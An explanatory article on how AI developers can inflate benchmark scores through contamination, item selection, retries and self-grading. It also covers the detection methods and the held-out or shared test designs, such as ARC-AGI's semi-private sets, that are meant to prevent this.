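# Shared, uncontaminated test sets for AI models, and how they stop developers from rigging benchmarks

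## What a benchmark is and how a developer can rig one

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. An item is one question or task, stored with its correct answer or with a program that checks the answer. Developers, the companies and research groups that build AI models, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and websites called leaderboards rank models by those scores. A developer who has seen the test items, or who picked them, can score higher without having built a better model. One response is a shared test set, for which many parties supply the items, all developers work under the same rules, and no single developer controls what is on the test. People disagree about the details, especially about whether developers should have any role in a test that their own models will take.

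### Items, scoring and the harness

Machine learning has long relied on splitting data into training data, which a developer may use however it likes, and test data, which serve only to measure the result. This separation was easy to enforce when everyone trained on the same small dataset. Language models now train on huge crawls of the web, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that whoever runs the test no longer knows what data a model was trained on. The same essay notes that practitioners put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had always wanted them locked in a vault.

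Scoring 500 multiple-choice items only takes counting the right answers and dividing by 500. But an item can also require the model to fix a bug in a large program. The model then works through many steps, using tools, before a second program tests the repaired code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results from the software that gives the model its tools and lets it act. People use the word "harness" for either. In the broad sense, the harness is all the software and settings used to run a model on the items and score it.

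### Why the scores matter

Chief executives report benchmark scores to shareholders, and the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, so a reader who wants to compare two companies' models will often find no common test. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks and then reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI alone highlighted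 ten that it had made.

Baack and his co-authors conclude that benchmarks now serve as marketing tools as much as scientific ones. That seems right, though their counts don't show why a company chose a given benchmark. It may have built its own test because nobody else had built one for that kind of task. They also looked only at press releases and company blogs, where companies probably have the strongest incentive to report good news.

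### Five equal developers

Suppose five developers, A to E, enter equally good models in a test of 500 items. Each model has a true score of 60%, meaning that it would answer 60% of items correctly if it had an endless supply of fresh items of this kind and one attempt at each.

On a fair test, each model should get about 300 items right. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If luck affects each model independently, the best of the five will on average score about 62.5% and the worst about 57.5%. So a five-point gap between first and last place is no evidence that these models differ in ability. Even slight rigging can also change who wins, since raising A's expected score by three points would give it a better than even chance of finishing first, up from one in five on a fair test.

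### Four routes to a rigged score

Rigging means raising a benchmark score, on purpose or by careless practice, by anything other than a more capable model.

The oldest way to rig a benchmark is to see the items in advance. If 100 of the 500 end up in A's training data and the model learns their answers, it gets those 100 right plus 60% of the other 400, for a total of 340, or 68%. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in training data, and they have measured it on a number of public benchmarks. The safeguard is a held-out set, which developers cannot see until their models have been tested, or cannot see at all.

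A developer who chooses the test items can raise its model's score without any leak. Suppose A writes 1,000 candidate items and tries its own model on all of them, and the model gets 600 right. A then submits 350 of those 600 and 150 that the model missed. Its model scores 70% on the finished test, while B to E gain only to the extent that their models find the same items easy. Every item may still be sound. A developer can also raise its score by leaving items out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. The reason was ordinary infrastructure trouble, but a developer who could choose to drop 23 items its model missed would turn 300 right out of 500, or 60%, into 300 out of 477, or 62.9%. A pooled set limits any one developer's influence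 because many contributors supply the items under common rules. The extreme case is a developer that pays for the whole test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it later advertised a model.

Retrying requires no access to the test items. Suppose A runs its model ten times on the 500 items and publishes the best run. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being correct, the ten runs will average about 60% and the best will score about 63.4%. A can raise its score further by changing what counts as success. Anthropic describes a measure called pass@k, the likelihood that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Under the same assumption, a model with a true score of 60% gets 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, on pass@3. Reporting pass@3 is fine as long as every developer's score is measured that way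 and labeled as such.

Something close to this has happened with real models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation, and it is hard to read any other way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that repeated private submissions to the popular leaderboard Chatbot Arena favoured large proprietary developers. Benchmark organisers can guard against this by setting the same limit on attempts for every developer and deciding beforehand which attempt counts.

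Finally, a developer can run the test or mark the answers itself. Suppose A's model gives 300 plainly correct answers and another 30 that are right in substance but in the wrong format. A's own checking program accepts all 330, for a score of 66%, but the programs that marked B to E rejected answers in the wrong format. Either policy is defensible, but a score under one shouldn't be compared with a score under the other.

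The choice of harness can matter more than that. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching the agent software alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a smaller effect. Across three harnesses, pass rates for each of two models differed by between 0 and 8 percentage points, though the test had only 50 tasks, so 8 points is a difference of four tasks. The machines that run the benchmark can matter too. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computing cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

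The safeguard against developers marking their own models is an outside organisation that runs every model under one published harness. Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but not for finding the most a model can do, which it thinks requires the leading commercial agent software. That software differs from company to company.

### Cheating, accident and practice

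The little evidence available suggests that the crudest kind of rigging is less common than one might fear. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with the score from Epoch AI's own runs. None of the eight differed significantly. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch AI's and two were lower, and coin flips would produce a split at least this favourable to the developers about one time in seven. However, the standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison could easily miss the sort of gain that ten retries would give. It also cannot detect contamination, because a model that has memorised an item will get it right in Epoch AI's runs too.

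*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaming more broadly. It split benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight big laboratories had publicly reported a score and those on which none had, then checked whether models looked more capable on the first group. The differences were not much larger than those from random splits. This is mildly reassuring about the industry as a whole, but it is little evidence of whether a particular company gamed a particular benchmark, since one laboratory's report was enough to put a benchmark in the first group.

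Part of the difficulty is that deliberate rigging and accidental contamination can produce the same high score. Accidental contamination can happen when a developer crawls the web for training data and collects a test that somebody has posted there. *C2LEVA* (2024) distinguishes intentional developers, who knowingly train on test data, from unintentional ones, who do so without noticing.

Finally, a developer may honestly prepare its model for a kind of task it knows will be tested, for example by training it on other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and say it is "not a malpractice", but it still skews comparisons between models. Among 56 models, they found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones built with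 the same amount of computing by about 7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same additional training on the relevant kind of task, the newer models' advantage vanished.

The remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Equal practice raised the average from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 87% of pairs of models in the same order, up from about 75%. All the models had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Doing the same with the largest commercial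 models would require their developers' cooperation, a lot of computing, and suitable training data, which may not exist for many tasks.

Practice of this kind can therefore stay legal. For the other two, rules that punish cheats but only warn the careless would be hard to apply, because an outsider can rarely tell which is which. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key. With AI models, the examiner cannot even inspect what the candidate studied. Even Branford and Kraft, who are critical of the industry, concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

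A safeguard that requires proof of intent will therefore rarely apply. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) instead proposes a "presumption of contamination", which depends only on whether exposure was possible. An item is treated as compromised if a web crawler could have reached it or a company could have kept it from an earlier test run. This is harsh on honest developers, and taken literally it disqualifies nearly every public benchmark. But a compromised item is dropped from everyone's score, so nobody has to accuse a developer of cheating. Unlike a notice asking developers to keep a file out of their training data, fresh items work even on developers who don't mean to comply.

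### Symmetric participation

Several of the safeguards above treat all developers alike. They are examples of symmetric participation, which means that every developer or model in the test has the same rights and duties in building and taking it. Symmetric participation has four forms.

- *Equal contribution of items.* Every developer supplies the same number of items. In the running example, A to E would write 100 each.
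- *Equal part in selection.* Every developer has the same say over which candidate items go into the test, for instance the same number of vetoes.
- *Equal timing.* All the models face the items at the same time, and no developer gets an earlier look.
- *Equal attempts.* Every developer gets the same number of scored runs, under the same rule about which run counts.

A test is also symmetric if the developers contribute no items and outsiders write and select them all. People disagree about whether that is better than taking 100 items from each developer. Giving all five developers unlimited attempts would also be symmetric, but it would favour whichever had the most computing power, so the number of attempts has to be small as well as equal.

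Giving every developer the same rights also does more for the ranking than for the scores. If all five models had trained on the same 100 test items, each would have an expected score of 68%. Their order would be as fair as before, but the scores would overstate how good the models are by eight points. Equal rights also don't make the scores comparable if each developer grades its own model with its own checking program.

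## Contamination: when a model has already seen the test

A model's training data can contain a test item in several forms. The form affects both how much the model's score rises and how likely anyone is to notice the contamination.

### Degrees of exposure

A model is most fully exposed to a test item when its training data contains the exact item together with its answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a search engine for the huge text collections used in training, and reports that a large majority of the contaminated items it found were of this kind. Items get into these collections in ordinary ways. The benchmark's makers may have used items that were already on the web, a quiz site may have copied the benchmark, or a blog post may have quoted an item as an example.

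A model's training data may instead contain the question without the answer. This contamination is milder, but it can still raise the model's score, for instance if a developer has a stronger model write an answer and then trains on it.

A paraphrase keeps the same problem but changes its wording, names or language. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for any training text that looks different from a test item but teaches a model enough to solve it.

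The weakest degree of contamination is a near neighbour, such as another exercise from the same chapter. Spiesberger's team tested whether training on similar text helps, using MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. They tuned Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public, on the non-duplicate training texts closest in meaning to MuSR's items. Accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% with one batch of texts and to 65.3% with another, which is no clear change. Tuning on duplicates, exact or paraphrased, raised it to between 86% and 88%. This evidence supports counting paraphrases as contamination and leaving out near neighbours.

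### Hard cases

Suppose the organisers draw the 500 items from a published physics textbook, and developer A's training data include the book. If the organisers copied the exercises at the end of each chapter, A's model has trained on the test, even though A bought the book in good faith. This wouldn't be the case if they had written new problems that require the physics in the book, because the model would have trained on the relevant material but not on the questions themselves.

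Questions made from the book's own sentences fall in between. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of question from the same research papers. For one kind, they blanked out words in a paper's abstract. For the other, a language model wrote a multi-step problem from a theorem in the paper. If exposure helps, a model should do worse on papers that appeared after its training data ends. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, three models did worse on later papers by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points in one set of papers, and three others by 0.7 to 2.3 points in a second set. On the multi-step problems, eight models did about 2 points better on the later papers. So exposure to the same text can help with one kind of question and make no visible difference to another. A reasonable rule is to ask whether having the text lets a model skip the work the question is supposed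 to test.

A different problem arises when test items are commonplace. Spiesberger's team found a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard task in Python courses. It would be odd to accuse a developer of contamination over items this common, but solving them shows little more than familiarity. In the same search, the team found duplicates of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, which is more worrying because contest problems are supposed to require some thought.

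### How much a leak adds to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *c* the share of items it recalls perfectly. It gets all of the recalled items right and a fraction *a* of the rest, so the observed score is

c + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − a).

For A, with a true score of 60% and a fifth of the items known, this gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, the same 68% as before. If recall works only a fraction *r* of the time, the gain shrinks from c(1 − a) to cr(1 − a).

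Because of the factor (1 − a), a leak raises a better model's score by less. If a leak gives away the answers to a fifth of the items, a model that would otherwise score 20% gets 36%, while one that would score 95% gets 96%. A leak that reaches every model therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are typical. If A's model would have missed all 100 leaked items, the score would be 80%. If it would have solved them all anyway, the leak would add nothing. The formula also assumes that a leak helps only on the leaked items, which is sometimes badly wrong. When Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Tuning on exact copies of half of MBPP fit the assumption better, with a gain of 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other.

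The MuSR result may not count as inflation. Olmo 3 got better at fresh items of the same kind, so its true score rose, much as it would after honest practice on the task. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles didn't improve, but it was close to guessing on those to begin with, so a small gain or loss would have been hard to detect.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for test items. Few developers publish their training data, so usually only the developer can do this. The standard method is to remove any training text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test item, but this misses nearly all paraphrases. Spiesberger's team ran several published filters on the duplicates it had confirmed. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%.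 Together, they removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, July 2026) describes how a German consortium's model, Soofi S, came to train on reworded questions from GPQA, including the hard subset GPQA Diamond. The team had built a dataset of paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA has no training questions, but its makers published the whole test as a single file with the default label "train", so the team's software treated the test questions as training questions.

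The team watched the model's benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing wrong. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the reworded questions came in, while a coding benchmark rose by 18.3 points over the same period. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its gain amounts to about 22 more correct answers. Some of those may reflect real learning, but nobody knows how many.

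Outsiders found the problem shortly after release by reading the published dataset. The team confirmed it, withdrew the GPQA scores and recomputed the averages without GPQA for every model in the comparison. It also found that the same mistake had let in three other benchmarks. It will now check each dataset against a list based on the original publications, and screen the training data for word overlap with its tests. Checking against the list would have prevented the accident, but the overlap screen probably wouldn't have, because overlap filters do poorly on paraphrases.

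A company that made the same mistake with secret data would have seen the same smooth curve, and no outsider could have corrected the mistake. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that open developers are more careless.

### Fresh twins

An examiner who can't see the training data can write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and check whether models do worse on it. The best-known attempt is GSM1k, which is modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems with the same number of steps as the old ones, without help from language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The final test contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

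Most of the work went into showing that the two sets were equally hard. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, people were right 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the twin than on GSM8K itself, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to show larger drops, which suggests memorisation. But the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The team suggested that either strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or leading developers filter their data more carefully. It thought the first explanation more likely,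 because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

The inflation formula supports the first explanation. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, leaking a fifth of the test adds one point to its score, and leaking all of it adds five. On 1,205 problems, the standard error at that accuracy is about 0.6 points, so a one-point gap would be hard to detect. The lack of a drop is therefore good evidence that these models could do school mathematics, but it does little to show that they had never seen GSM8K.

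Rewording old test items takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses more contamination. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote two rewordings for each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 science questions. None of the five open models they tested showed an advantage on the original wording that suggested exposure. To check how well this method detects exposure, they then deliberately contaminated four models. Scores on leaked items rose 25 points in the leaked wording and 19 points in paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would detect only the 6-point difference and miss about three quarters of the effect, with an uncertainty range from half to all of it.

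Rewording a test can also make a model look contaminated when it isn't. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng (2026) in which models that had not seen HellaSwag, a test of common sense, lost about 21 points on paraphrases of it because the new wording was harder for them. An examiner therefore needs control items that no model has seen, reworded in the same way.

Comparing a model's scores on old and recent questions can miss contamination. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, models had scored lower on problems published after their training data ended. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the problems without changing their solutions, and the clear drop in scores disappeared. They caution that the absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

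### Recall, markers and item order

Another approach is to check whether the model can recite a test item when given only its start or its identification number. Long and arbitrary details, like the exact wording of a comment in a program, are strong evidence because skill alone would not produce them. Less arbitrary details are weaker evidence. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a result by Liang and others (2025) that models could name the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but they also managed up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. Most of their success on SWE-bench may therefore be informed guessing. A failure to recite also proves little, since a model can benefit from a solution that it cannot quote.

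A benchmark's makers can prepare for contamination by putting a canary string, a random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a file that included it. The method fails if someone copies an item without the string, and it cannot show whether the exposure changed the score. Canary strings are also rare. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that BIG-bench has one, while the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not.

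A more rigorous test uses the order of the items. If the order in a benchmark file is arbitrary, the published order is no more likely than any other to receive the highest probability from a model that has never seen the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability that a model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled versions. A clean model has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The method detected contamination from a 1,000-item test that had appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

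This test has a guarantee against false alarms, but it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. It also detects only copies that keep the original order. If A's model learned 100 items from scattered web pages or from paraphrases, the test would probably miss them.

Whatever the method, "no evidence of contamination" may just mean that the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive roughly how large a leak must be before an audit will catch it. Let *m* be the number of items and *e* the average difference in the detector's reading between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the leaked share must be at least about

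2.49 / (e√m).

With 500 items and a detector that separates seen from unseen items by half a standard deviation, this comes to 22%. A's leak of 100 items, which is worth eight points, would fall just below that threshold, at 20%. The formula is only a rough guide. When the three researchers used it to choose how many items to check, it failed in all nine setups that had passed their validity checks. They also found verbatim copies easier to detect than paraphrases.

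Detectors don't have a good record in practice. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Shihab et al., 2026) tested them on 25 models and reported that only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were right.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are bugs from 12 open-source Python programs. A model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled this version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

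OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, each of which makes the other worse. The first is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report. Others checked for fixes to different bugs. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If an honest solver could pass none of them, its score could be at most about 84%, and the best model at the time had already scored 80.9%.

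The second reason is contamination, which helps a model most on these faulty problems, because a model that has seen the real repair can supply the detail that the bug report left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't specify. According to the model's written reasoning, Django, the program being repaired, added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes, as any programmer might, so this is another hard case. It seems right to count it as contamination, since the task is set before version 4.1 existed and the release notes give away part of the answer.

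OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the real repair and the hidden tests in front of it, and up to 15 turns to coax out details. The worst cases that OpenAI published were these:

- *GPT-5.2*, given a fragment of the description, named the right class and method and produced the condition that the repair had added.
- *Claude Opus 4.5* named the right file and method, reproduced the code that the repair had changed, and quoted a comment from it word for word.
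- *Gemini 3 Flash*, given only the task's identification number, produced details of the description and the repair, including the exact line numbers.

The GPT-5.2 case is the least convincing. OpenAI says the model produced the exact repair, but it put the new lines a little earlier in the function than the real repair did, and the fragment it received already revealed half the solution. The comment and the line numbers are much harder to explain without prior exposure. An examiner who holds the answers might also reveal some of them, so OpenAI had a second model check the strong cases for that. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

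*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to count the tasks that models had already seen. Each model received a task's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, without the code. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the repair or its tests on more than 18%. The lower figure better indicates how much the scores are inflated, because the higher one includes cases where the model only named the right file or function.

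*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how contamination affects scores. When the cases it flagged as contaminated were removed, the success rates of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, they fell by up to 55.9%. The drops were larger for harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they exceeded 20% for tasks that take one to four hours and stayed below 10% for tasks that take less than an hour.

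*BenchChecker* interprets this pattern as models relying more on memory when the work gets harder. That may be true, but the inflation formula gives such a pattern even if models recall the same share of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model recalls a fifth of each, and its true scores are 80% on the easy tasks and 30% on the hard ones. Its measured scores are then 84% and 44%. Removing the recalled tasks brings them back to the true scores, a relative drop of about 5% on the easy tasks and 32% on the hard ones.

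Other coding benchmarks seem to be less contaminated. OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-bench Pro, its suggested replacement, and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a whole repair. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared the successful solutions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on its own tasks with the original programmers' code. The similarity scores were between 0.08 and 0.16, far below what copying would produce, which rules out recitation on those tasks. A model could still remember the idea behind a repair and write it in its own way. *SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic now screens several SWE-bench versions for signs of memorisation and leaves flagged problems out of its headline scores.

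### Private tests made from new papers

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ArxivRoll, which avoids old items by generating a new private test from recent research papers every six months. Each test is used once and then published. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or choose the sentence that comes next. The resulting rankings agree fairly well with Chatbot Arena's, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.76.

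The team also uses these tests to estimate how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. If a model scores *p* on a public test and *q* on a private one in the same field, its "rugged score" for that pair is 2(p − q)/(p + q). A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. The full measure averages this over all pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner. The Qwen and Phi families scored highest on this measure, with some models above 1.

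These numbers are weak evidence of cheating. Putting sentences in order is a different skill from answering the questions on a public benchmark, so an uncontaminated model could be much better at one than at the other. Some of the private scores also look like formatting failures. The sample ordering item has four options, so guessing should get about 25%, yet Qwen3-14B scored 4.7% on the computer science items, where the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 2.0%. The team allowed only 50 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so a model that reasons at length before answering may never have reached its answer. That would lower *q* and raise the rugged score without any leak. Much of the work on GSM1k went into ruling out this kind of mismatch, and ArxivRoll's automatic generator has no comparable check.

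## Held-out testing: what secrecy protects and how it wears out

Because detectors miss so much contamination, many benchmark organisers try to prevent it by keeping all or part of the test from developers. How well this works depends on what they hide, how the hidden items reach the models, and how often the organisers reuse those items.

### What organisers can hide

The mildest form of secrecy is to publish the questions and hide the answers. Developers run their own models and send in the results for scoring. No model can then pick up the answer key from the web, but developer A could still pay experts to answer the 500 questions and train its model on their work. The design is safest when nobody knows the answers yet. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes one such contest, CAFA 5, held on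 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. In it, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results.

Organisers can also hide the questions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a test of how well models command 30 languages. Only the scores and a few examples that aren't part of the test are public. Developers can learn what kind of question to expect but can't train on the questions themselves. However, outsiders can't repeat the test or look for faulty items.

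A compromise is to publish a practice set alongside the private one. Half of the items in FACTS Grounding, for example, are public. Outsiders can study the public half, and the organisers can compare a model's scores on the two halves. Suppose 250 of the 500 items in the running example are public, and A's model has memorised 100 of those. It scores 76% on the public half and 60% on the private half. Luck alone typically produces a gap of about 4 points, so a gap of 16 would be easy to detect.

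Finally, organisers can retire each item after one use. The Konwinski Prize, a software-repair contest, freezes submitted models for three months and then tests them on bug reports filed in the meantime. An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for another contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Single-use items have little time to leak, but every round needs a new set. If one round's items are harder than another's, scores from the two rounds aren't comparable.

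### ARC-AGI's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that combines several of these designs. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

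Each version has a public, a semi-private and a private set. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes below for the first version, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) for the second, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for the third.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,120 | 120 | 120 |
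| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

The private set is for programs that the organisers can run themselves. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, they run each entry on four graphics cards for at most 12 hours, without an internet connection. This protects the tasks well, but it shuts out the leading commercial models, because their developers don't hand over copies.

Those models take the semi-private test. Under its current policy, the ARC Prize Foundation sends the tasks to a developer's servers after the developer agrees to retain no data. Each evaluation is a single run costing at most $10,000, and developers shouldn't expect repeated feedback while tuning a model. ARC Prize leaves web search off because an agent may find answers online during a run, and its search queries may expose hidden tasks online. ARC Prize admits that tasks may still leak slowly, so it calls the set semi-private and releases a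 new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. In 2024, a team led by Ekin Akyürek scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, while Jeremy Berman scored 58.5% and 53.6%. The organisers treated a gap of more than 10 points as overfitting, meaning that a system does better on the data its makers worked with than on new data of the same kind. None of the other five entries had a gap above 7. Overfitting isn't misconduct here, since the public tasks exist for people to practise on, but a ranking based on them would have put Akyürek's team first even though Berman did better on the semi-private tasks.

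The current limits are harder to defend. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts an outside entry's score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. If a system would solve 70% of such tasks in the long run, the difference between its scores on two randomly drawn sets of 120 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points. An honest entry would fail the check more often than not, unless the two sets match much more closely than random draws would. For ARC-AGI-3 the limit is 15 points, and it isn't clear which score should be higher, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

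A small gap isn't always good news either. ARC Prize watches for a gap that narrows over the years, because that could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap also has to narrow as models approach 100% on both sets.

The secrecy rules can themselves affect the gap between public and semi-private scores. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a solver that scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, the highest verified score at the time. Land reports that the ban on retaining data lowered the solver's accuracy in that run and changed its costs. Some of that gap may therefore not be due to overfitting.

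### Items on a company's servers

Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an AI test is harder to keep secret than a school exam. Pupils forget most of the questions, but a commercial model receives the full text of every item, and its developer can log that text and later train on it, deliberately or by accident.

Sculley and colleagues therefore propose, as a strict rule of thumb, treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Many companies let users turn off prompt logging. But the organisers then have to trust the company not to change its policy, and every researcher who handles the items has to use the right settings every time.

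This rule may be too strict, or at least too simple. It implies that ARC-AGI's semi-private set leaked the first time the foundation tested a commercial model on it, and that any private test leaks once organisers run it through a company's servers. But a model can't have trained on items that its developer first received during that model's own test, so the first score is still sound. Reusing the items, however, favours developers who have taken part before, even if all of them now follow the same rules. Suppose A's servers logged all 500 items last year, and E is entering for the first time this year. Only A's new model could have trained on the test.

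The rule is also a precaution rather than a response to known cases. The leaks Sculley's team describes happened in other ways. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, for instance, a research paper had described the hidden test data, and a few teams found the paper and used it. Sculley's team also worked at Kaggle, which can run entries on its own machines without network access, so it has an interest in the conclusion that other kinds of testing are unsafe. The conclusion seems right for tests that organisers intend to reuse for years, but if they use a test once and then publish it, it hardly matters whether anyone logged the items.

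### Practising on lookalikes

A hidden test can lose much of its value even if none of its items leak. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model invent and solve new tasks in the style of the public ones, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of practice tasks. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the model will already have practised on something close to many of them.

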